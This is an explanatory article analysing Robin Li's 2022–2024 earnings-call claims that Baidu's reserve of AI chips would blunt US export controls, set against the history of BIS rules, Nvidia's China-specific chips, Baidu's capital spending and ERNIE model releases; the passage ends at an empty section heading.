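# Robin Li on how US chip export controls affect Baidu

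## The export controls and Baidu's need for chips

Baidu is a Chinese internet company that runs a large search engine and develops ERNIE, a family of large language models. Most developers build and run such models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which are made by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of the most advanced GPUs to China, and Baidu's investors wanted to know whether it could keep developing ERNIE if it could no longer buy them. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, told them in 2023 and 2024 that the near-term harm would be small, because Baidu already held a reserve of chips and could later use less advanced ones.

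Access to chips mattered because Baidu had staked a good deal on its ERNIE models. Search advertising pays for Baidu's AI work, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw users away from search. Baidu opened its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to the Chinese public in August 2023. Li presented a stronger model, ERNIE 4.0, on 17 October 2023, the same day US officials announced much tighter chip rules. Baidu also designs its own Kunlun AI chips, so it was not wholly dependent on Nvidia even then.

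### Training and inference

How much a chip shortage hurts depends on what the chips are used for. One use is training, which builds or improves a model. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its prediction for each next word with the actual word, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly. They often repeat this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

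A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, and training it on a single GPU would take far too long, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results at every step before starting the next, and one slow link can hold up the rest. Training therefore depends heavily on how much arithmetic each chip does per second and on interconnect speed, which is how fast the chips pass data to one another.

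Inference is the computation a trained model does, with its parameters fixed, each time it answers a request. One user's question does not depend on another's, so a company can send them to separate servers that never need to communicate. Weaker chips make the answers slower or more expensive, but a company cut off from Nvidia's best products could still expect to keep an existing chatbot running, while training a better one would be harder. The difference between inference and training is one of degree, since the biggest models need several linked chips even to answer one question, and developers can train on weak chips if they have enough chips and enough time.

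### The American rules from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls, which require sellers to get a licence rather than banning sales outright. For advanced chips bound for China, BIS has mostly presumed it would refuse the licence.

The US government first acted by sending letters to Nvidia and its rival AMD in late August 2022, and followed with a general rule on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain items for manufacturing chips. It therefore affected Chinese firms that design their own chips as well as those that buy Nvidia's.

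Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its interconnect speed was at least 600 gigabytes per second and its score on a measure now called total processing performance was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered both the A100 and the newer H100, which is about three times as powerful.

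The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below only one of them. It built the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers with slower links, 400 gigabytes per second in the A800's case, and did not reduce the A800's computing speed. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the original restrictions never limited the performance of the individual processors sold to Chinese companies. Moving a given amount of data between two A800s takes 50% longer than between two A100s, which slows training somewhat but matters little for inference that fits on one chip. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip close to the one the rule was meant to deny them.

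The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that interconnect speed would no longer count. A chip would need a licence if it exceeded the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, lists the thresholds as a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

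Administration officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. BIS's simpler change, to stop counting interconnect, appears to have been enough. It put the A800 over the limit because that chip has the same score as the A100, 4,992. The density test did more to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one large one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the new criteria controlled many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre ones that aren't needed to train a leading model.

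The 2023 package also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, such as Baidu, so they could no longer buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary without one. BIS also gave chip factories a list of warning signs to help them spot restricted designs from Chinese customers, and added two Chinese developers of advanced chips to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. A Chinese firm that designed its own replacement for an Nvidia chip could therefore still struggle to find a manufacturer.

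Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, a little under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls begins. Its fast memory still makes it well suited to inference. The H20 stayed on sale in China until April 2025. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, reports that the US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the chip would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. A policy group cited in the story argued that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. If that is right, the H20 could also be used for training, though it was poorly suited to it, and the distinction between training and inference chips is less firm than the design of the rules implied.

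The block on H20 sales did not last. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 Is a Powerful Chip* reports that Nvidia said US officials had assured it of licences to resume sales, despite objections from the Republican chair of the House committee on China.

### The H200, and China's own restrictions

The United States then loosened its controls much further. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau would judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American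 customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* puts the new ceiling at a performance score of 21,000. The H200 scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold that had restricted the A100. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before going on to China. They would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

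Baidu was among the Chinese companies for which the US approved AI chip sales. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that sellers had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, or just under 5 percent of the total for Baidu. Approval only permits shipment, and it was not clear how many of these chips had gone to China.

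Much of the obstruction now came from China. In September 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, told large technology companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the workstation chip to stay within the US limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025), citing the Financial Times, names Baidu among the companies that received the instruction.

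The order was narrower than some early headlines implied. Bloomberg issued *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) as a correction after the Financial Times removed the word "all" from its account of which Nvidia AI chips the regulator meant. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources.

Chinese officials were similarly reluctant about the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, under Chinese import licences that kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland.

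By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Chinese officials withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people told Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. It is unclear from the article whether Baidu was one of them. The article also cites a report by The Information, a technology publication, that companies could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but that officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. This division makes engineering sense because Chinese chips are a poorer substitute for H200s in training than in inference.

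Prices reflected the short supply. One of AsiaOne's sources said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would put the price at $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. If the count is right, Nvidia must have booked most of those sales in other quarters or not at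 all.

Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tightened the rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's chips can pay to use them in a data centre elsewhere, such as Malaysia. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls like this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

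Li made his remarks in 2023 and 2024, well before most of these events. At the time, Chinese companies had lost or were about to lose access to the A100, H100, A800 and H800. For much of that period, the H20 was the best Nvidia product they could lawfully import, and Chinese officials had not yet told anyone to cancel an order.

### What an earnings call is

Li gave his answers on the earnings calls of Baidu, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Publicly traded companies usually hold these calls every quarter, shortly after they publish their results. Baidu's executives read prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokerages and advise clients on whether to buy the stock. Anyone may listen, but journalists and the public normally cannot ask questions. An analyst typically gets one turn and has little chance to press for a number if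 the answer is vague. No auditor checks what the executives say, and Li, as a large shareholder, had an obvious interest in sounding calm.

Each call begins with a legal notice about forward-looking statements, which describe what the company expects, plans or believes will happen. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over an incorrect forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection does not cover statements about the present or the past.

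Li's remarks included both a claim about the present and a forecast. He said Baidu held a substantial reserve of chips, and he would have taken a real legal risk by making that up. His forecast of how long the reserve would last depended on how fast Baidu used its chips, how large the next ERNIE model would be and what else the company managed to buy, and he had a good deal of legal room to be wrong about it.

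## What Li told investors, call by call

### The forerunner of November 2022

Baidu's management made a version of the argument before ERNIE Bot existed. On the earnings call of 22 November 2022, about six weeks after the first general rule, Lincoln Kong of Goldman Sachs asked how the restrictions would affect Baidu's cloud, self-driving and wider AI businesses, and which of them depended most on advanced chips. Management replied that the impact would be "quite limited" in the near future. It said that much of Baidu's AI business did not need the most advanced chips, and that Baidu had enough in stock for the parts that did. It also said that Baidu could get almost the same results from chips the rule did not restrict, and that the rule did not cover chips for cars.

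The speaker named Kunlun as a longer-term option. Baidu already used the chip for some of its own large computing tasks and for outside customers. He said Kunlun had helped make text and image recognition on Baidu's platform 40% more efficient. He also expected the restrictions to open up a market for Chinese chip companies, and thought Baidu's own chip business would eventually benefit.

The speaker seems more likely to have been Dou Shen, the head of Baidu's cloud unit, than Li. AllMind AI's transcript, *BIDU Q3 2022 Earnings Call*, and the news site Quartz credit Li, but other press reports credit Shen. The speaker starts many sentences with "so", which Shen does elsewhere on the call and Li does much less often.

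### Three answers, November 2023 to May 2024

Nobody mentioned export controls or chip supply on the call of 22 February 2023, which is recorded in AllMind AI's *BIDU Q4 2022 Earnings Call*. Li talked mostly about ERNIE Bot, which Baidu was about to launch. He also described the four-layer architecture that he later relied on in his answers about chips. The layers are cloud infrastructure, a software framework called PaddlePaddle for building and training models, the ERNIE models themselves, and applications such as search. Baidu controls all four, so it can adjust each to suit the others. The bottom layer, which Li now gave as "cloud infrastructure", had been chips in the answer of November 2022.

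On 21 November 2023, five weeks after the US government tightened the rules, Thomas Chong of Jefferies asked how the new restrictions would affect Baidu's AI development, products and user experience. Li replied that they would have "limited impact" in the near term. According to AllMind AI's *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, he said Baidu had "a substantial reserve of AI chips", which would let it keep improving ERNIE Bot for "the next year or 2 years". He added that inference required less powerful chips, and that the reserve and "other alternatives" would support many applications.

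He was less optimistic about the long run. He said that difficulty in getting the best chips would "inevitably" affect the pace of AI development in China. (The transcript has "AI divestment" instead of "AI development", one of several transcription errors.) Baidu was looking for alternatives, which he admitted were not as advanced as the best American chips. It had also adapted PaddlePaddle and ERNIE to work with different kinds of chips for both training and inference.

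Miranda Zhuang of Bank of America raised the matter again on 28 February 2024, asking about the impact of the latest restrictions, any news on alternative chips, and how Baidu would keep up with its overseas peers over the next few years. Li now called the near-term impact "minimal". Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* records him repeating that the reserve would let Baidu go on improving ERNIE for "the next one or two years". He said that in the long run Baidu might not have access to the most advanced GPUs, but its software would make up for that and "the user experience will not be compromised".

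That was a more optimistic long-run forecast than he had given three months earlier, when he conceded a slower pace of development. He also left much of Zhuang's question unanswered. He gave no news of alternative chips. She had asked about overseas peers, but he said Baidu's technology gave it an advantage over domestic ones.

Baidu restarted its forecast for the chip reserve at every call, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. Taken literally, the November statement meant that the chips would last until some time between November 2024 and November 2025, and the February statement made both dates three months later. Rong Luo, the finance chief, gave the same one or two years in May. These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, since the range is a year wide and Baidu may have bought more chips between calls.

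On 16 May 2024 Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked how Baidu could keep its lead "given the chip shortage in China". According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Li replied that Baidu cared more about useful applications than about having the most capable model. He said Baidu had recently joined GPUs from different makers into one large cluster, which let it use less advanced chips effectively. Earlier in the call he had called this an important breakthrough because imported GPUs were hard to get. Baidu's chip reserve, together with the chips it could buy on the market, should be enough to support "millions of AI applications". He thought China would eventually "form an ecosystem of its own", probably with weaker chips but very efficient Chinese software.

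By May, Li's claim about the chip reserve had narrowed. In November and February he had said it would let Baidu keep improving ERNIE, which takes training. In May he said only that it would support applications, which mostly takes inference, and did not say for how long. Luo's estimate on the same call covered Baidu's business in general. Li may have been answering a different question, but from May onwards he no longer told investors how long Baidu could keep training better models with the chips it had.

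"Millions of applications" is also a poor measure of how much computing a company can supply, because the computing needed depends on how many requests the applications send and how long the answers are. A thousand little-used applications might need less computing than a single busy one.

### August and November 2024

By the 22 August 2024 call, Li routinely discussed mixed-vendor clusters in his prepared remarks. Motley Fool's *百度(BIDU)2024 年第二季度财报电话会议实录* (2024), an English transcript under a Chinese title, records him saying that Baidu had improved its ability to combine GPUs "from more vendors" for training and running models. He presented this as a selling point for the cloud business, which would gain flexibility and a larger market share, and did not mention export controls.

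The analysts didn't ask about export controls either. They asked about competition among Chinese chatbots, AI in search, cloud margins, weak advertising, AI agents and robotaxis. In *The Good, Bad and Ugly of Baidu's 2Q 2024 Earnings*, South (2024) reserved "ugly" for the stagnation of Baidu's core advertising revenue, which had fallen 2% in a year. On the November 2024 call, analysts again asked nothing about export controls or how much of the reserve was left, although the shorter end of Li's original forecast ran out that month.

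### The missing name

Li did not mention Kunlun in any of the three answers. He spoke of "alternatives" in November 2023 and "less advanced chips" in February 2024, and in May 2024 he said PaddlePaddle worked with more than 50 chips, many of them designed in China. Kunlun does not come up at all on the calls of February 2023, November 2023, May 2024 and August 2024. It is also absent from Li's prepared remarks in May 2023 (AllMind AI, *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call*) and February 2024 (Insider Monkey, *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024).

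This is odd, because Kunlun was the centre of Baidu's longer-term plan in the 2022 answer, and Zhuang's question about alternative chips gave Li an obvious chance to mention it. Li offered no explanation, but one guess is that Baidu had little to gain from advertising its own designs. Under the October 2023 rules, chip factories were supposed to watch for restricted Chinese designs. Investors who took "alternatives" to mean Kunlun were assuming something Li had not said.

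### The argument, premise by premise

Li concluded that Baidu could keep its lead in China despite the controls. He supported this with five claims, some much stronger than others.

The reserve matters most for training, where weaker chips are a poor substitute. A GPU usually works for years and can train one model after another, so "one or two years" presumably meant the time until the next ERNIE model, or growing user traffic, needed more chips than Baidu had. Investors had little way to judge when that would be, since Li never gave the number or type of chips.

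His claim that inference can run on less powerful chips is technically sound, but it concerns the chip that a single request needs. Baidu's total need also depends on how many requests arrive. ERNIE handled about 50 million a day in December 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and more than 600 million by August. The answers also got longer, from about 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per request in May to about 1,700 in August, as calculated from Baidu's figures. On the August call, Luo said that putting AI-generated results into search took "a lot more computing capacity" and would reduce profit margins in the short term.

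Of his arguments, Li returned most often to software efficiency. On the May 2024 call, for example, he said Baidu could split a user's request into tasks and send only the hardest to its large models, leaving the rest to small, cheap ones. Such savings are real, but they work on any chips, so competitors can make them too, including American ones with better hardware. To show that software makes up for weaker chips, Li would have needed to compare Baidu's costs with theirs, but his figures compared ERNIE only with its own earlier versions.

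He also argued that Baidu could do without the most capable model. In May 2024 he said that solving every high-school maths problem might not be the highest priority, and that for many applications it mattered more to give users convincing reasons to buy the right product. If that is right, Baidu needs less training and can get by with fewer top chips. But Li was not consistent about this. In his November and February answers, he had cited ERNIE's standing as the most powerful model in China as evidence that the controls had done little harm. Just after his answer to Zhuang in February, he told another analyst that even the world's most powerful language models were "still not good enough for a lot of applications". He concluded that there was plenty of room for smaller models and other new techniques. The remark could equally mean that customers were waiting for stronger models, which would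 take more training.

The last claim, that Baidu's Chinese rivals face the same limits, means Baidu could fall behind American developers and still come out ahead at home. The domestic ranking probably mattered more to Baidu's revenue, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. However, a rival that had bought more chips before October 2023 would suffer less from the same limits, and Li did not say how Baidu's reserve compared with those of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

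### What a 98% cut in inference cost shows

Li gave his best-known number on the November 2023 call, when Kong of Goldman Sachs asked how Baidu would stay ahead. He said the inference cost of ERNIE Bot had fallen by 98% since its first version in March, so the same hardware could handle 50 times as many queries per second. The two figures are consistent, since if a query needs only 2% of the computing it used to need, the hardware can answer 50 queries in the time it once took to answer one.

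In May 2023 Li reported that queries per second had risen almost tenfold since March. In February 2024 he said inference for ERNIE 3.5 cost about 1% of what it had for the March 2023 version, which implies a hundredfold gain, and in May 2024 he again said about 1%. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first year after a hurried launch, when there was presumably a lot of waste to remove. The February figure is for ERNIE 3.5, which is not Baidu's strongest model, and Li did not give a separate figure for ERNIE 4.0.

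If the numbers are accurate, they are good evidence for his claim about inference. Baidu made most of the fiftyfold gain before requests grew twelvefold between December 2023 and August 2024. Had the whole gain come during that period, it would have more than offset the growth. From February to May 2024, the reported cost stayed at about 1% while traffic kept climbing.

Li's example is much weaker evidence about training than about inference. He credited the saving to "end-to-end optimization" and did not break it down. Developers commonly make inference cheaper by serving a smaller model, storing its parameters in fewer bits, or answering many users' questions in one batch, but none of these methods makes it proportionately cheaper to train a new model. The hardware in his example is also the same before and after, so it doesn't test how Baidu would manage with weaker chips.

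Li gave a better figure in May 2024, when he said ERNIE's training efficiency had risen to 5.1 times its level of March 2023. He did not define training efficiency. If it means the amount of training Baidu gets from a given set of chips, the gain over those 14 months was about a twentieth of the gain in inference. If the next model required ten times as much computing as the last, Baidu would still need to use about twice as many chips or run them for about twice as long, even with a 5.1-fold gain.

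On the November call, Li gave a separate 98% figure. He said 98% of training time on Baidu's platform was "valid", meaning that the company lost only 2% of it to chip failures and other interruptions. That is an impressive record for large clusters, but eliminating every remaining interruption would add only about 2% to the useful time.

If Baidu can answer its users with fewer chips, it can use the others for training, provided that they are powerful enough and that it doesn't need them to handle growing traffic.

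### Scarcity as a reason to buy ERNIE

Li also argued that the controls would bring Baidu customers. When Zhuang asked on the November 2023 call which of Baidu's AI products could become the biggest source of revenue, Li said that some customers still preferred to train their own models, but that the GPU restrictions would slow this. He said they would find training a large model from scratch very difficult and turn to a finished one such as ERNIE. Baidu would then earn money each time their software sent ERNIE a request, and he expected inference to become a major source of revenue in the long term.

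He gave Kong a broader version of the same forecast. He said high-performance chips were scarce, data and skilled people were in demand, and the upfront investment was huge, so the industry would soon consolidate around "a select few" foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Baidu's would "certainly" be one of them, he said. Fortune reported that month that he had called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources". Baidu had just released a new model, so he had an obvious commercial interest in other companies believing this.

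The 2022 answer also included a prediction that Baidu would benefit from the restrictions, but through sales of Chinese chips. A year later, the expected gain was from selling access to a model instead.

The first half of the reasoning is persuasive. A company that cannot get enough GPUs, or can get them only at a very high price, is less likely to train a large model. But it would not necessarily choose ERNIE, because it could buy access to another Chinese developer's model, or download an open one and run it on a modest number of chips. Li knew that open models were competition, since he said in May 2024 that Baidu was working to make ERNIE more efficient than they were.

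Baidu was also making money from the customers who were expected to give up training their own models. Its cloud unit rents computing power to these companies. In the first quarter of 2024, generative AI brought in 6.9% of the unit's 4.7 billion yuan in revenue, or about 320 million yuan, and most of that still came from renting out computing power for training. If a shortage had stopped customers from training, Baidu would have lost some of this business before income from inference had grown enough to replace it. The business also made it awkward for Li to criticize, in his answer to Chong, rivals that invested in start-ups and then sold them computing power to train models. He said Baidu had not made such investments, but it was selling computing power for training too.

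The growth in requests to ERNIE is consistent with Li's prediction but is weak evidence for it. In November 2023 he said a large and rising number of the queries came from Baidu's own products. Baidu made three of its smaller models free in May 2024 and sharply cut the price of its two main models in July. Daily requests tripled between the May and August calls, but lower prices could explain much of that increase even if every customer had been able to buy all the GPUs it wanted.

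## Evidence on the chip reserve from purchases, spending and filings

Outsiders did not know how many chips Baidu had, what type they were, or how much computing the next ERNIE models would take, so they could not check directly whether the reserve was enough. A reserve sufficient for a model slightly larger than ERNIE 4.0 could be far too small for one ten times larger. Press reports of orders, Baidu's accounts and its later models give a rough idea of what chips it had.

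### Orders from Nvidia and Huawei

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. Reuters' summary of the report, carried by Malay Mail (2023), doesn't break the orders down by company. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the companies were stockpiling A800s for fear that the US government would ban those too, which it did that October.

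Only the smaller part of the order seems to have arrived. *Nvidia's $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by World Trade Scanner, reports that by late October Nvidia had delivered its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the new rules were due to take effect in mid-November. The US government then told Nvidia that the rules applied immediately. This stopped the early deliveries, and Nvidia had to cancel the remaining orders unless it got licences, which was unlikely. The story puts the 2024 orders from major Chinese companies, including Baidu, at more than $5 billion.

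Other outlets, such as the South China Morning Post, repeated the Journal's report, so the account of the lost orders depends on one set of unnamed sources. The change of date is better supported because Nvidia disclosed it in a filing on 24 October (Lim, 2023, *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*).

When Li told investors four weeks later that Baidu had a substantial reserve, he was therefore probably describing chips that had already arrived. They may well have been enough for a year or two, as he said, but Baidu had planned to have many more. According to the Financial Times' figures, four-fifths of the four companies' orders, by value, were for delivery in 2024.

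If the companies had split the 100,000 A800s equally, Baidu would have received 25,000, at about $10,000 each. At 40% of their top speed, a fairly typical rate for training, those chips would do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. This is close to outside estimates of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. An equal share would have been enough to train a model on that scale if Baidu could link the chips efficiently and did not need them to answer users' requests. Baidu also owned A100s, which it had mainly used to train ERNIE until then.

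Baidu also ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips from China's Huawei in August 2023, for use in 200 servers, according to The Financial Express' *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia*, a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Huawei had developed the 910B as an alternative to Nvidia's A100. Huawei had delivered about 1,000 of the chips by October and was due to deliver the rest by the end of the year. One of the sources said Baidu was preparing for a time when it might no longer be able to buy from Nvidia.

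The order was worth about 450 million yuan, or about 281,000 yuan ($38,600) per chip with the servers included. That is nearly four times the A800 price implied by the Financial Times' figures. The A800 price seems to cover only the processor, but the cost of the other server parts would probably not explain the whole gap.

Reuters called the order tiny compared with what Chinese companies usually bought from Nvidia. It amounted to about 6% of an equal share of the A800s, so it can't have added much to the reserve. But it shows that Baidu was planning for a shortage before the US government tightened its rules.

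### Capital expenditure

Rong Luo, the finance chief, told investors more about the reserve than Li did. On the May 2024 call, according to Equibles' transcript, he estimated that the reserve would last one or two years and said Baidu had made "a large purchase" in 2023, which had arrived in stages. He expected capital expenditure to be lower in 2024 because high-performance chips were unavailable in China.

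Baidu's accounts fit this description. The table shows its capital expenditure in millions of yuan, taken from its results for 2023 (Baidu, 2024), its results for 2024, and its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). The first-half figures are the annual totals minus the last two quarters.

| Year | First half | Second half | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 8,286 |
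| 2023 | 4,001 | 7,189 | 11,190 |
| 2024 | 4,156 | 3,978 | 8,134 |
| 2025 | 6,700 | 5,373 | 12,073 |

Baidu's capital expenditure was 80% higher in the second half of 2023 than in the first, about when the A800s and the Huawei chips would have arrived. The increase of 3.2 billion yuan would cover the Huawei order and 25,000 A800s, which would have cost about 1.8 billion yuan. But capital expenditure also includes buildings, ordinary servers and other equipment, and the accounts do not show how much Baidu spent on AI chips.

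Spending then fell by 27% in 2024, as Luo had predicted. Baidu had plenty of money, ending 2023 with 205 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, about 18 times its capital expenditure that year.

Luo's explanation does not quite fit the claim that Baidu had enough chips. If Baidu spent less because it could not get the chips it wanted, it would presumably have bought more had they been available. But Nvidia's H20 was on sale in China for most of 2024, so the low spending might instead mean that Baidu saw no urgent need for more chips of that quality. The accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

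He also told investors to expect 2024 to include a full year of depreciation on the 2023 purchase. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. Baidu's total depreciation of fixed assets still fell, from 7.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 6.8 billion in 2024. Charges on other equipment must have fallen by more than the new chips added, which suggests that the purchase was not enormous relative to Baidu's existing equipment.

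### The warnings in the annual report

Baidu sounded much less confident in its 2023 annual report, filed in March 2024, shortly after Li called the near-term impact "minimal". It wrote that new export controls could limit its access to advanced chips, hold back its work on AI and on its own chip designs, and materially harm its finances. It also warned that Chinese companies might not find other suppliers in time or on acceptable terms. The passage does not mention a chip reserve or any period for which Baidu expected to be safe.

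This is weak evidence that Li was misleading investors. In this part of an annual report, companies list almost anything that could go wrong, say little about how likely it is, and tend to leave out reassuring facts, partly for legal protection. Li's reassurance was also about the near term, while the report set no time limit on its warnings. He had conceded in November that the controls would eventually slow AI development in China.

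If anything, the annual report understated the problem. In March, Baidu wrote that new controls could limit its access to advanced chips. Two months later, Luo told investors that high-performance chips were unavailable in China that year.

### When the reserve should have run out

Li first forecast that the reserve would run out between November 2024 and November 2025. In his second forecast, both dates were three months later, and Luo then forecast that it would run out between May 2025 and May 2026. The reserve looks suspicious because each forecast gave it another one or two years, and there are three likely explanations.

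One possibility is that Baidu kept adding chips. Luo said the 2023 purchase had arrived in stages, and Huawei still had about 600 chips to deliver when Reuters reported on the order. But Baidu had already ordered these chips before Li's first forecast, so he had presumably counted them. Baidu may also have bought H20s, though its low spending in 2024 makes a large purchase less likely.

Another possibility is that Baidu used its chips more slowly than it had expected. Its software was becoming more efficient, but requests to ERNIE were growing fast and the models Baidu was adding also needed training, so its total need for computing was probably not falling.

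The simplest explanation is that "one or two years" was a loose estimate that nobody at Baidu recalculated for each call. The range is so wide that all three forecasts could be right even if Baidu added no chips. A reserve that ran short at any time between May and November 2025 would fit all of them.

Baidu's spending rose at about that time. It spent 6.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, 61% more than a year earlier, and a further 3.4 billion in the third quarter. The increase is consistent with the reserve becoming too small roughly when Li and Luo had said it would, but also with Baidu having more customers for its computing power. In the last quarter of 2025, its subscription revenue from renting out AI chips was 143% higher than a year before.

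Some of the older equipment may also have lost much of its value. In the third quarter of 2025 Baidu wrote down its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan, more than its capital expenditure in any of the four years. It attributed the loss to its "Core asset group" and did not say whether this included chips. Its fixed assets fell by 3.8 billion yuan over the year, even though it spent about 4 billion yuan more on new ones than it charged in depreciation and amortisation. This implies that very roughly half of the write-down was on fixed assets, a category that includes servers and buildings. If the assets written down included AI servers from 2023 or earlier, part of the reserve was by then worth much less to Baidu than it had paid.

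### ERNIE after October 2023

On the February 2024 call, Robin Li said the chips Baidu had in reserve should let it take ERNIE 4.0 "to the next level", as the journalist Li Dan (2024) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

Baidu had launched ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023, seven months after the first version of ERNIE Bot. It released a faster variant, ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, in June 2024, but did not release ERNIE 4.5 until March 2025, 17 months after ERNIE 4.0. It released ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025, just as the longer period in Li's first forecast ended, and updated it in January 2026. Li was therefore right that Baidu would keep releasing better models for two years.

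However, the releases are weak evidence that the reserve was enough. Baidu could have trained the later models partly on chips it bought or made after Li spoke. It also decides how large each model is and when to give it a new version number. A company with too few chips would probably train a smaller model or take longer, and would still have something to release. The 17-month gap is equally consistent with such a shortage and with Li's stated preference for useful applications over the most capable model.

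In his first two answers, Li had called ERNIE the most powerful model in China, but by early 2025 that was difficult to maintain. In January DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released an open model that drew worldwide attention. In February Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would be free from 1 April. Some observers saw the decision as an admission of defeat, according to Dao Insights, a site that covers Chinese business.

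ERNIE's decline was not mainly due to a lack of chips. DeepSeek, under the same export controls, reported using only about 2,000 H800s for the main training run of the model underlying its January release. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, but Baidu almost certainly had access to more computing power than that. The comparison supports Li's claim that Baidu had enough chips to keep building competitive models, but undermines his suggestion that its software and engineering would keep it ahead of domestic rivals.

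### How journalists and analysts read the claim

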